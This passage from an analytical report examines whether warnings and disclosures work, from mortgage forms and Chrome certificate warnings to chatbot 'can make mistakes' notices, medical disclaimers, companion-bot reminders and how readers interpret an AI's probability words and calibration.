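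A second experiment had much the same result. In 2010 Congress ordered the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to merge the overlapping mortgage forms. The bureau tested drafts on consumers in ten rounds, then paid for a controlled comparison, described in Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013). In the comparison, 858 people in 20 places answered questions about loans, each using only the old forms or only the new ones. The study also varied whether the loan had a fixed or adjustable rate, whether it was easy or hard to understand, and whether the person had taken out a mortgage in the past five years. With the two kinds of form, this made 16 combinations.

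People answered 59.3% of 39 questions correctly with the old forms and 76.2% with the new ones. The scoring slightly overstated the new forms' advantage, because anyone who skipped a follow-up question after an earlier mistake was marked wrong on both questions. On the 29 questions that everybody had to answer, the advantage was 14.8 points rather than 16.9. Scores for the loan amount rose from 44.4% to 79.6%, but scores for the interest rate, which most people could already find, rose only from 81.9% to 86.6%.

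People did significantly worse with the new forms on one question, about closing costs. The bureau worked out where they had gone wrong, revised the form and retested it on consumers before issuing its final rule. Ten rounds of smaller tests had apparently not revealed the mistake, and a readability score would not have revealed it either.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that disclosure cannot be fixed, if "fixed" means that people who read a form understand more of it. Both agencies tested forms they had helped design, using questions they had chosen, so the exact gains deserve some caution. But it is hard to dismiss an improvement of 15 to 20 points in two studies with more than 800 people each.

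The results of the mortgage-form tests are weaker evidence against the rest of the argument because participants sat in a quiet room with the form in front of them and somebody asking about it, so nearly everyone noticed it and read at least some of it. Lacko and Pappalardo point out that a borrower at a real closing may face time pressure, a stack of other documents, and a lender who is trying to mislead her. In a later presentation, *Improving Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2008) noted that the Federal Trade Commission's own cases had shown that the existing disclosures did not prevent deception.

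Neither experiment measured whether people ended up with better loans. In the first, the task closest to a real decision was identifying the less expensive loan, and 24% still chose wrongly with the prototype. In the second, people with the new forms gave slightly more reasons for the loan they preferred (an average of 3.09 instead of 2.68), but people who give more reasons don't necessarily choose better. Lacko and Pappalardo hope that clearer forms will also increase competition among lenders, which might benefit even borrowers who never read the forms, but the experiments could not show this.

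### Chrome's certificate warning

Software companies can observe how enormous numbers of people respond to warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. Users evidently don't ignore every warning. They clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, a quarter of Chrome's equivalent warnings, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections.

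Chrome's own warnings about insecure connections did much worse, and users turned back from only about three in ten. Browsers show these warnings when they can't confirm a website's identity or when the encryption is too weak. Felt and colleagues at Google wanted users to understand the warning, or at least to turn back if they didn't.

They rewrote the text following the best advice they could find. The old version referred to "a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted" by the user's operating system. The new one had the heading "Your connection is not private" and a single sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. The rewrite lowered the text's reading level from grade 11.0 to grade 6.6 on SMOG, another readability formula.

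The researchers measured comprehension using 7,537 answers from people who had to answer a question to get past a website's paywall. Each person saw a picture of a warning, with the text from Chrome or another browser in a neutral layout. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. The right answer was that a hacker might read the email, and the wrong one was that the computer might get malware. With the old text, 37.7% chose correctly, compared with 49.2% with the new text. Guessing between the two options would have produced a score of about 50%, so the old text seems to have misled readers, and the new text seems only to have stopped misleading them.

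Another question was what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% correctly picked bank statements, whichever text they saw. Most chose "All of the above," which included documents on their own computer. People sensibly rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a movie site, but they did so with either text.

So a drop of more than four grades in reading level produced one modest gain in comprehension. Felt and colleagues suspect that the advice they followed was contradictory. They had to be brief, simple and free of jargon but also specific and complete, and they chose brevity. A longer or more technical text might have worked better.

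To measure whether users heeded the warning, the researchers ran an experiment on users of pre-release versions of Chrome in the summer of 2014. The new design had a bright blue button for the safe choice. To continue to the site, users had to click a gray "Advanced" link and then a second link that it revealed. Some users saw the new text in the old design, which let the researchers separate the effect of the wording from that of the design.

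| Text | Design | Users who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording alone made almost no difference, but the new design raised adherence by 26 percentage points. When Google released the gray version to everyone, adherence among users who shared their statistics rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the improvement.

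The surveys and the field experiment involved different people, so they can't show whether users who understood the warning were more likely to heed it. But the wording stayed the same when the design changed, and a quarter of users are unlikely to have learned about network attacks from a change such as a blue button. Many of them must have turned back without knowing what the danger was. In half of cases, Chrome users decide what to do about these warnings within 2.1 seconds, which leaves little time to learn about the danger.

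### Protecting people who do not understand

The more often the danger is real, the more a warning protects people who turn back without understanding it. Felt and colleagues could not tell which of the warnings in their experiment marked an attack. Slides on their project list many innocent causes of warnings, such as a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software, or the login page of a public wireless network. Someone who turns back from a false alarm loses access to a harmless website.

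Let *p* be the chance that a warning marks a real attack, *H* the harm to someone who continues during an attack, and *C* the cost to someone who turns back needlessly. A design that steers more people away does good on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Suppose that one warning in 100 is real and an attack costs its victim £1,000. Steering someone away then saves £10 on average. If turning back needlessly costs £5 in lost time, the average cost is £4.95 and the design is worth having. If it costs £20, because the person needed the site to pay a bill on time, the average cost is £19.80 and the design does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and the real value of *p* may be much lower.

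The average also hides large differences between people. For a dissident whose government is watching the network, *H* might be prison, while someone looking up a film has little to lose. A user who understood the warning could consider this, along with how far she trusts the network and whether the site normally works. Because the blue button is the same for everybody, there is good reason to let users override it and to keep trying to explain the danger. People who misunderstand a threat can also find reasons to ignore a warning. In an earlier study that Felt and colleagues cite, one participant reasoned, "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen," but using a Mac doesn't protect against an attack on the network.

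Users also have to be able to override the warning in practice. Felt and colleagues wanted to convince users without tricking them, and worried that some would miss the "Advanced" link and think they had no choice, or would switch to another browser. They monitored Chrome's help center and saw no complaints from people who couldn't find the link, though people who don't know it exists are unlikely to complain about not finding it.

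Steering people toward one choice is much harder to defend when a message is meant to let them decide according to their own values. A hospital that raised enrollment in a trial by making the "I agree" button bright blue would achieve adherence of a kind, but it would defeat the purpose of asking for consent. Steering people away from suspicious websites rarely raises this problem, because nearly everyone who turns back has the same goal of keeping strangers out of their email.

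Steering also requires a safe action to steer people toward. Chrome stops the connection before it shows the warning, so a user who doesn't understand the warning is safe if she does nothing or presses the most obvious button. The designers could protect her because they knew what she should do and made it the easiest option.

A mortgage form offers no such action. A borrower who refuses to sign might lose a house she can afford, and the right loan for her may be wrong for her neighbor. For some individual terms, though, the law could create a safe default. If lenders could add optional credit insurance only when a borrower asked for it, the 30% who overlooked it even on the better form would not pay for it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument supports this kind of remedy, because borrowers would benefit without having to read anything.

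With a chatbot's standing notice, the easiest action is still the risky one, because a saver who ignores the notice already has a figure she can use. Making the notice bigger or brighter would not give her a safer option. The chatbot's maker could replace the figure with a link to the tax authority's current limit, so that the quickest way to get a number was also the safest. To do that, the maker would have to recognize which questions are risky and know a reliable source for each.

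## The notice that AI can make mistakes

Unlike Chrome's warning page, a chatbot's standing notice has no safe button to press, so its effect depends on its wording. *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT's notice as of January 2026: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Several experiments have used a shorter version that ends "Check important info." Gemini and Claude carry similar notices, which also say that any answer may be wrong and advise the user to check.

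### What people say they do

Most American adults already know that generative AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 of them in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a joint project of Google and the Ad Council, which makes public service advertisements. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and people who never used it were about as aware of this as people who did. Only about 20% said that it rarely or never does. This group has the most to learn from the notice, which is at best a reminder for the others.

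The survey also asked people whether they check AI results, and let them answer in their own words. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they check at least sometimes. The rest of the sample did not get the question, skipped it or wrote something irrelevant, so those 669 are 45% of everyone surveyed. Only 13% of those who gave a usable answer said they always check. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues think these people could miss errors that are hard to spot, such as the saver's own £25,000.

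People may also overstate how careful they are, so records of real conversations are a useful comparison. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies to chatbots. About three quarters of the replies responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of those, users asked for support for the answer or disputed it, and in the rest they continued without doing either.

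The two figures are compatible. The 75% is a share of people and the 28.7% is a share of replies, so someone who questions one answer in four can truthfully tell a survey that she checks sometimes. The conversations also don't show what users do outside the chat. A user who looks up the tax authority's website and then keeps chatting counts as having accepted the answer, and one who reads the answer and closes the app isn't counted. But a user who types "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although she has only consulted the same chatbot again. Questioning was also concentrated in some conversations. Among those with at least five relevant replies, users in the most skeptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers.

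Kelley and colleagues also showed people sample notices and let them highlight the words they liked or disliked. People disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes or can be inaccurate, and preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy." Kelley and colleagues conclude that companies should avoid repeating vague warnings, except perhaps to new users, and should give clear advice on how to check.

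This may be good advice, but the highlighting is weak evidence for it. People also liked hearing that AI is "constantly improving," which gives them no reason to check its answers. Readers can like a notice and still misunderstand or ignore it, and a company has its own reasons to prefer a notice that doesn't put customers off. The written comments are more informative. Some people wanted to know how often AI is wrong, which subjects it is more reliable on, and exactly how to double-check its answers, all of which a company could add to its notice.

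### Experiments with general warnings

Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people respond to doubtful AI answers and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. The experiments behind this conclusion vary considerably in what effects they could have detected.

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each written so that two diagnoses were plausible. For each case, students chose a diagnosis, read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT of why the other one was correct, and could then switch. Some students also saw a prominent display of ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

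The title overstates the result. The students gave the advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier studies, so a notice had little reliance to reduce. The 95% confidence interval is also wide enough that the notice could have halved the odds of a switch or more than doubled them. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so switching was not necessarily a mistake.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the notice on a misleading article written mostly by ChatGPT. The article argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, people who read the article agreed with its claims more than people who read an unrelated one. Placing ChatGPT's notice after the article made no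 detectable difference.

Another group first read a passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and state falsehoods. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but they agreed with the article as much as the other participants did. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers did not know enough economics to find the article's flaws.

In a second experiment, with 620 people, some readers saw a correction after the article, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarized the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced agreement with the article's claims. Among readers who got both the correction and a passage about AI's flaws, agreement was statistically indistinguishable from that of people who had never seen the misleading arguments. But the correction alone did not reduce agreement significantly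 more than the passage alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that specific messages work better than general ones. A chatbot's maker would also find it hard to add such corrections, because writing one requires knowing that the answer is wrong, and a maker who knew that could change the answer instead.

Greussing and colleagues showed 508 German adults a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen with a fictional chatbot. Some first read that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality. This had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Fifty-five percent of all participants failed a question that checked whether they had taken in what the study told them about the chatbot's sources, but excluding them didn't change the result. The chatbot's answers were correct, so a reader who took the warning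 seriously and checked them would have ended up believing them. It therefore isn't obvious that the warning should have made the answers less credible.

None of these three experiments could show whether a notice makes people reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones. The medical cases had no single right answer, the economics article was misleading, and the sunscreen advice was accurate.

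In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each person answered, saw advice from the AI model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be wrong about half the time. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a fixed reminder that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem." The table covers people whose first answer differed from the advice.

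| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% |
| Switched to the advice when it was wrong | 56% | 44% |
| First rate divided by second | 1.17 | 1.62 |

Without the reminder, people followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. With it, they were better at telling the two apart. The ratio between the rates of switching to right and wrong advice changed significantly (p = 0.04), although neither rate did by itself. Bo and colleagues also tried two more elaborate interventions, one of which highlighted the words with the highest model uncertainty, but neither significantly improved the ratio.

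This is the best result for a general warning in the experiments here, but it is fragile. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio when the same people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. With several measures and two tasks, one result at p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Each person saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it.

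It is also odd that a reminder to verify seemed to work, because the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources. If the effect is real, the reminder probably made people reread the question and think again. That can help with a logic puzzle, which contains all the information needed to solve it, but it would not help a saver who doesn't know this year's tax limit.

### Why a specific warning might do better

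A general notice can prompt a user to apply what she already knows, and a warning about a particular weakness can add to that knowledge. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings about particular weaknesses on 225 people, who had to identify birds, label satellite images or spot fake hotel reviews. The researchers simulated the AI so they could decide where it failed. Of every 30 items, it was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones but only three of the ten in its two weak categories, such as similar woodpeckers. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate overall. For items in the weak categories, one group also saw the AI's accuracy on that kind of item.

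Some arithmetic shows what such a line could be worth. Suppose a person working alone gets 70% of items right, whatever the category.

| What the person does | Right on 20 ordinary items | Right on 10 troublesome items | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI on everything | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Ignores the AI | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| Ignores it only in the troublesome categories | 19 | 7 | 26 |

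If a general warning frightened her off the AI altogether, she would lose a point. With a specific warning, she would gain four, because she would know when to use her own judgment. It would also take less effort, since she would have ten items to worry about instead of 30.

The real participants gained less than this. People who had the descriptions were significantly more accurate at identifying birds and judging reviews than people with no AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without the descriptions. With satellite images there was no significant difference, probably because people were already about 90% accurate unaided. Blanchard and colleagues credit the descriptions with improving the detection of errors across all three tasks, which overstates the results. The descriptions helped most clearly with woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answer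 often went along with its mistakes, unlike people who also saw the description.

Telling people how often an AI is wrong doesn't always help them correct for it. Among the hotel reviews, the AI was right only 20% of the time on those with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review is either genuine or fake, anyone who reversed the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. Yet participants who saw the description did no better on these reviews than participants who did not. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know what to do with the information. They could presumably read "20% accurate" but did not realize that they should reverse the AI's answer. Adding a line such as "the opposite answer is usually right" might have helped.

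People who saw the descriptions also tended to rely more on the AI for items without descriptions. This was sensible in the experiment because the AI was nearly always right about those items. A chatbot's maker can't be as sure that it has found all the chatbot's weak spots. If a company warned users that its chatbot makes mistakes about tax but didn't mention pension rules, some might assume that its answers about pensions are reliable.

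For the saver, a specific notice might read: "Tax limits change, and this chatbot sometimes gives old ones. Check the current limit on the tax authority's website." It would appear only with questions about tax, so people should be less likely to ignore it than a notice that is always there. None of these experiments tested such a notice on a chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how carefully people examine answers on riskier and less risky subjects, so the case for specific warnings still depends more on reasoning than on experimental results.

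### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots sometimes used to add a fairly specific warning to their answers about symptoms or drugs, saying that they were not doctors or that the user should see one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that AI models included medical disclaimers in 26.3% of their answers to health questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025, a drop of about eight percentage points a year.

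The 2022 figure is a shaky starting point because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another company's model might have used disclaimers much more or less often that year. By 2025, fewer than one answer in 100 had a disclaimer. The count covers only disclaimers in the answers themselves, so an app whose answers have none may still show a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes.

Even when disclaimers were more common, they were rare where they would have been most useful. A wrong answer about whether two drugs are safe together can hurt somebody within hours, but across all years and models, disclaimers accompanied only 2.5% of answers about the safety and interactions of medicines. They accompanied 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 14.1% of answers about managing and treating symptoms.

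How much users lost depends on whether they had paid attention to the disclaimers. If they ignored every one, they lost only some repetitive text. But if one reader in 20 checked an answer because of its disclaimer, disclaimers would have led to about 13 checks per 1,000 answers at the 2022 rate and 0.5 at the 2025 rate. Over millions of health questions, that would be a serious loss, even though most readers had ignored the disclaimers.

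The one-in-20 figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, which covered all subjects, users were more likely to question an answer that contained a disclaimer. When an answer had a disclaimer, users were about 1.5 times as likely to ask for support, and about 1.7 times as likely to dispute the answer, relative to accepting it. So at least some users seem to pay attention to disclaimers. But chatbots may add them mostly to answers about risky or disputed matters, which people would question anyway.

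Putting a disclaimer back on every medical answer would probably make it another notice that is always there. The case is stronger for putting it back on answers about emergencies and drug interactions, with an instruction the reader can follow at once, such as asking a pharmacist.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some required notices are about what the chatbot is rather than whether its answers are right. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions (chatbots that simulate a continuing personal relationship) to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. They must do so at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a reminder every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. For adults, the company must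 disclose that the companion is artificial only if a reasonable person might be misled.

A fixed notice is better suited to telling users that a companion chatbot is not human than to warning them about mistakes. The chatbot is not human in any conversation, so that notice always applies, whereas only some answers contain mistakes, so users have to work out when the warning matters.

Opponents of the reminders argue that they can harm the lonely people they are meant to protect. The argument goes roughly like this:

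1. Most people who choose a companion chatbot already know that it is software.
2. So the reminder teaches them nothing.
3. Some of them are lonely, and the conversation comforts them because it feels like company.
4. A reminder that nobody is there can spoil that comfort and make them feel more alone.
5. The law sets the reminder by the clock, so it may arrive when the user is most distressed.
6. So for these users the reminder may do harm without informing them.

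The first premise is plausible for adults who downloaded an app that advertises an AI companion, but less so for young children or people who are losing touch with reality. A reminder might matter a great deal to them. The first premise also supports the second less than it seems to. Some patients in clinical trials could explain random assignment but still believed they would get the treatment they needed. A user might likewise agree that her companion is a computer program but still believe it misses her when she is away, or would call for help if she were in danger. "You are not talking to a human" doesn't correct either belief. A more specific message might, such as "This program cannot contact anyone for you," if that is true.

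The fourth premise is an empirical claim and could be wrong. Some people confide in a chatbot because no human is listening, and they may find the reminder reassuring. Others might feel briefly sad and then call a friend. An experiment could settle much of this by randomly varying the reminder and measuring users' loneliness, distress and time spent chatting over several weeks. Until somebody runs one, it makes sense to keep a plain disclosure at the start, when it can still affect whether a person begins to confide, and to be more cautious about interrupting a distressed adult every three hours. Children are a different case because they are less likely to know already that they are talking to an AI.

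### Who has to catch the mistake

Another objection to notices is that they shift the blame from the company to the customer. A company can sell a product it knows is unreliable, tell customers to check important information, and then treat any harm as the fault of a customer who didn't check. On this view, the notice is mainly meant to protect the company in court, and it serves that purpose even if no user reads it.

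*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known test of this strategy, which failed. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline pointed to the correct rule elsewhere on its website and argued, as Blanchard and colleagues recount, that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to compensate him. It noted that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

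That reasoning is a problem for any company whose notice tells customers to check its chatbot's answers. But the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It also did not rule on whether a clear notice that the chatbot's answers could be wrong would have changed the outcome.

Courts have also held professionals responsible for relying on a chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues describe cases in the United States and Canada in which judges penalized lawyers for submitting citations that a chatbot had invented. The judges faulted the lawyers for not checking the citations and did not accept the software's error as an excuse. The airline and the lawyers each had to answer for information they passed on to people who depended on them. The saver who asks ChatGPT about her own tax gets the information directly, so if she breaks the rules, the tax authority will hold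 her responsible.

Advertising strengthens the objection. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company that posts the disclaimer also markets the system, and that promoting the system as reliable can suppress the skepticism the disclaimer is supposed to create. Users who repeatedly hear that a product is brilliant, and see one gray line saying it makes mistakes, can hardly be blamed for believing the advertisements.

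The objection doesn't mean that companies should remove their notices. AI does make mistakes, and about one American in five did not seem to know it in 2025. But the objection does show that whether a company has warned its users is a separate question from whether it should pay for their losses. If courts gave a company no credit for a notice that users have been shown not to understand, the company would have little reason to display one just as a legal defense, and more reason to find out whether the notice works.

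Checking for mistakes can also take much less work if the chatbot's maker does it instead of each user. If a million savers each spend two minutes checking the same tax limit, they spend more than 33,000 hours in total, and some will still get it wrong. The maker could check the limit once a year. Kelley and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, say they are wary of putting too much of the burden of accuracy on users.

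Only the user can make some checks. A chatbot's maker can know that the annual Isa limit is £20,000, but the chatbot can't account for the £5,000 a user already put into another Isa in April unless she mentions it. If a notice prompted her to check for other Isa payments, she would be able to do so.

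## Likely, probably, not sure: how readers interpret an AI system's uncertainty

Unlike a standing notice, an uncertainty statement can tell a reader which answers most need checking. If a chatbot writes "probably" about one claim and "certainly" about another, the reader has a reason to check the first claim, but only under three conditions:

1. The system's confidence is calibrated. Of the answers it is 80% confident in, about 80% are right.
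2. Its words follow its confidence. If "likely" goes with answers it is 80% confident in, the same word doesn't also go with answers it is 50% confident in.
3. The reader takes the words as intended. She reads "likely" as a chance of about 80%.

When people trust wrong answers, any of these conditions may have failed, and the remedies differ. A developer can retrain an overconfident model, but even a perfectly calibrated model will mislead people who take its words to express a different level of confidence.

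Researchers have to estimate how confident a model is because they can't look it up. They use the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, or they ask the same question several times and see how often the answers match.

### What "likely" means to people and to models

Sherman Kent of the CIA studied words such as "likely" and "probably" because intelligence reports are full of them, and a reader may not have the same odds in mind as the analyst. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; final version in *npj Complexity*) compared the percentages AI models gave for 17 such phrases with those 123 people had given in an earlier survey. For "likely," GPT-4's typical answer differed from people's by 15 percentage points. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model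 that uses the word for an 80% chance while a human reader assumes about 65%. According to Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an account of the research from Kejriwal's university, models and people differed significantly on 13 of the 17 phrases but agreed on extreme ones such as "almost certain."

The survey tested comprehension in a narrow sense, because it asked people what the words meant to them. The models' results are harder to interpret. The researchers gave each model a statement such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable it was that they would. This tested how the models read the words, and a model that reads "likely" as 80% may still write it when its confidence is higher or lower than that.

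Some of the statements were also plausible in themselves, such as one about a museum getting crowded on weekends. A model that already assigns a high probability to this might give a higher number than the word "likely" alone would justify. Earlier research has found that models do this much more than people do.

Tang and colleagues separately tested how well GPT-4 chooses words to express uncertainty. They showed it a list of 20 measurements, such as heights, and had it choose a phrase to describe the probability that the next one would fall in a given range. GPT-4 did better than random guessing, but it tended to keep the same phrase when the probability changed.

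GPT-4 is now several generations old. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign numbers to 11 expressions of probability, each shown without a surrounding sentence. Compared with averages from 20 older studies of people, the models ranked the expressions in the same order and agreed on "impossible," "even chance" and "certain," but they still gave most of the others higher numbers than people did.

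The gap was smaller than in the earlier study. On average, the models placed "likely" and "unlikely" about five points higher than people did (about 48 versus 42.5). The newer models, the missing context and the different human figures could all have contributed to the change. Fifteen points is probably an overestimate of the gap for "likely" in a current chatbot.

The newer study also tested whether models interpret probability words the same way they use them. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse. For the larger models, then, the number a model gives for "likely"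 is a reasonable guide to when it would use the word, at least when it is given the number to express.

An average can still be a poor guide to how a particular person reads a word. On average, people took "possible" to mean a chance of about 37%, but people in the older studies tended to read it as either close to zero or close to 50%. A chatbot that used "possible" to mean about 37% would therefore match few of its readers' interpretations.

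### When errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose a woman's boiler has broken down. A repair visit costs £100, but she could fit a new sensor herself for £70. If the old sensor is the problem, she avoids the visit. Otherwise, she pays for both. Buying the sensor saves her money on average only if there is more than a 70% chance that the old one is the problem.

A user asks a chatbot what is causing a fault, and it replies that the sensor is "likely" to be the problem. The chatbot is 80% confident, and if that probability is right, buying a new sensor would save her £10 on average. But she takes "likely" to mean 65%, so she doesn't buy one.

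Whether the misreading hurts her depends on how often the chatbot is right. Let *h* be the chance she takes from the word, *w* the chance it normally stands for when the chatbot uses it, *c* the chatbot's confidence in this answer, and *r* the share of such answers that are right. Her total error is:

*h* − *r* = (*h* − *w*) + (*w* − *c*) + (*c* − *r*)

The terms on the right are the reading, wording and calibration errors. Here the reading error is −15 points, and the wording error is zero because *w* and *c* are both 80%. The table shows what happens as the chatbot's accuracy changes.

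| Share of such answers that are right | Her total error | Average result if she had bought the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −25 points | Saves £20 |
| 80% | −15 points | Saves £10 |
| 65% | 0 | Loses £5 |
| 50% | +15 points | Loses £20 |

If the chatbot is underconfident and its "likely" answers are right 90% of the time, its error adds to hers and she misses a larger saving. If it is overconfident and those answers are right only 65% of the time, the two errors cancel, and she is correct to leave the sensor alone. Teaching her that "likely" means 80% would then cost her money. Before an app explains its terms to users, it should therefore make sure the terms match how often its answers are right.

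AI models are more often overconfident than underconfident, so reading "likely" cautiously may often protect people. But people also tend to take "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than models use it for, which can make overconfidence more harmful. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that her boiler is unlikely to leak over the weekend when its estimate is 20%. She takes the word to mean 12% and goes away. If such boilers actually leak 30% of the time, the chatbot underestimated the risk by 10 points and she underestimated it by 18. Petridis and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that calls side effects "unlikely," which could leave a patient more reassured than the model's own estimate justifies.

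### Whether the words follow the model's confidence

The boiler example assumed that the chatbot used "likely" consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by checking how often its other answers to the same question contradicted that sentence. They then calculated the model's average confidence when it used each expression of uncertainty and measured how well this average predicted its confidence when it used the same expression again.

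For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from a different set. A reader who had learned from experience how far to trust GPT-5's "probably" on one subject could be badly wrong about it on another. The average errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 8 and 12 points. That may be less impressive than it looks, because the confidence behind its phrases varied little. This makes the confidence easy to predict, but it also means the phrases don't help a reader decide what to check.

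When an AI system is often wrong about things it calls "very likely", the cause may be poor calibration rather than an unusual use of the phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared people's readings of phrases with numbers they calculated for GPT-4o. People put "very likely" at 85% on average, and the figure for GPT-4o was 36%. Duan and colleagues chose the numbers that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right, so the low figure doesn't show that GPT-4o uses "very likely" when its confidence is low. If GPT-4o wrote "very likely" when it was 85% confident and was right 36% of the time, the result would be much the same, even though the phrase would mean 85% to both the model and its readers.

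The figures for single phrases are also weak evidence. The figure for "likely" was zero, which taken literally would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word.

Users most need an AI system's wording to give them an accurate impression of how often its answers are right. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, came close to measuring whether it does. They paid online workers to rate how confident thousands of AI-written sentences sounded, and trained a small program to predict the ratings. They then used calibration error to compare the confidence a model's wording conveyed with its accuracy. This measure groups answers by confidence, finds the difference between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right, and averages these differences, weighting larger groups more. If a reader is 90% confident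 in 40 answers, of which 20 are right, and 80% confident in 60 answers, of which 48 are right, her calibration error is 16 points, all from the first group.

On a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-5 mini got only about 20% right, and its wording had a calibration error of 48 points. Instructing the model to express doubt where it was uncertain reduced the error to 34 points. This is a useful gain from one instruction, but anyone who took the model's wording at face value would still have been far too confident.

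Readers probably vary more than these figures suggest, because Tao and colleagues treated ratings far from the average as mistakes and kept fewer than 13,000 of 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings were undoubtedly mistakes, but others may have come from people who read the phrase differently, and a chatbot has to serve those people too.

Developers can also train models to express uncertainty better. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models for giving confidence scores that matched how consistently they answered. Another model then turned the scores into phrases, which it could adapt to the reader. People preferred the results to the best competing method's in an average of 96% of comparisons on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. This is evidence about which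 wording people like, but they may still misjudge the odds it is meant to convey.

A model can also report its confidence faithfully and still be wrong. If it gives the same outdated tax limit every time someone asks, "certainly" accurately describes its confidence. Liu and colleagues therefore treated faithfulness and calibration as separate goals and rewarded the models for both.

### What models know and what readers think they know

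Readers judge an answer by more than words such as "likely." Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people how likely an AI model's answers were to be right and compared their estimates with the model's own confidence. They call the difference the calibration gap.

They also looked at discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's discrimination and its readers'.

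A reader can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 60% of its answers right, and a reader is 60% confident in every one. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her choose which answers to check. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that good calibration in AI models, similarly, does not always help in ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

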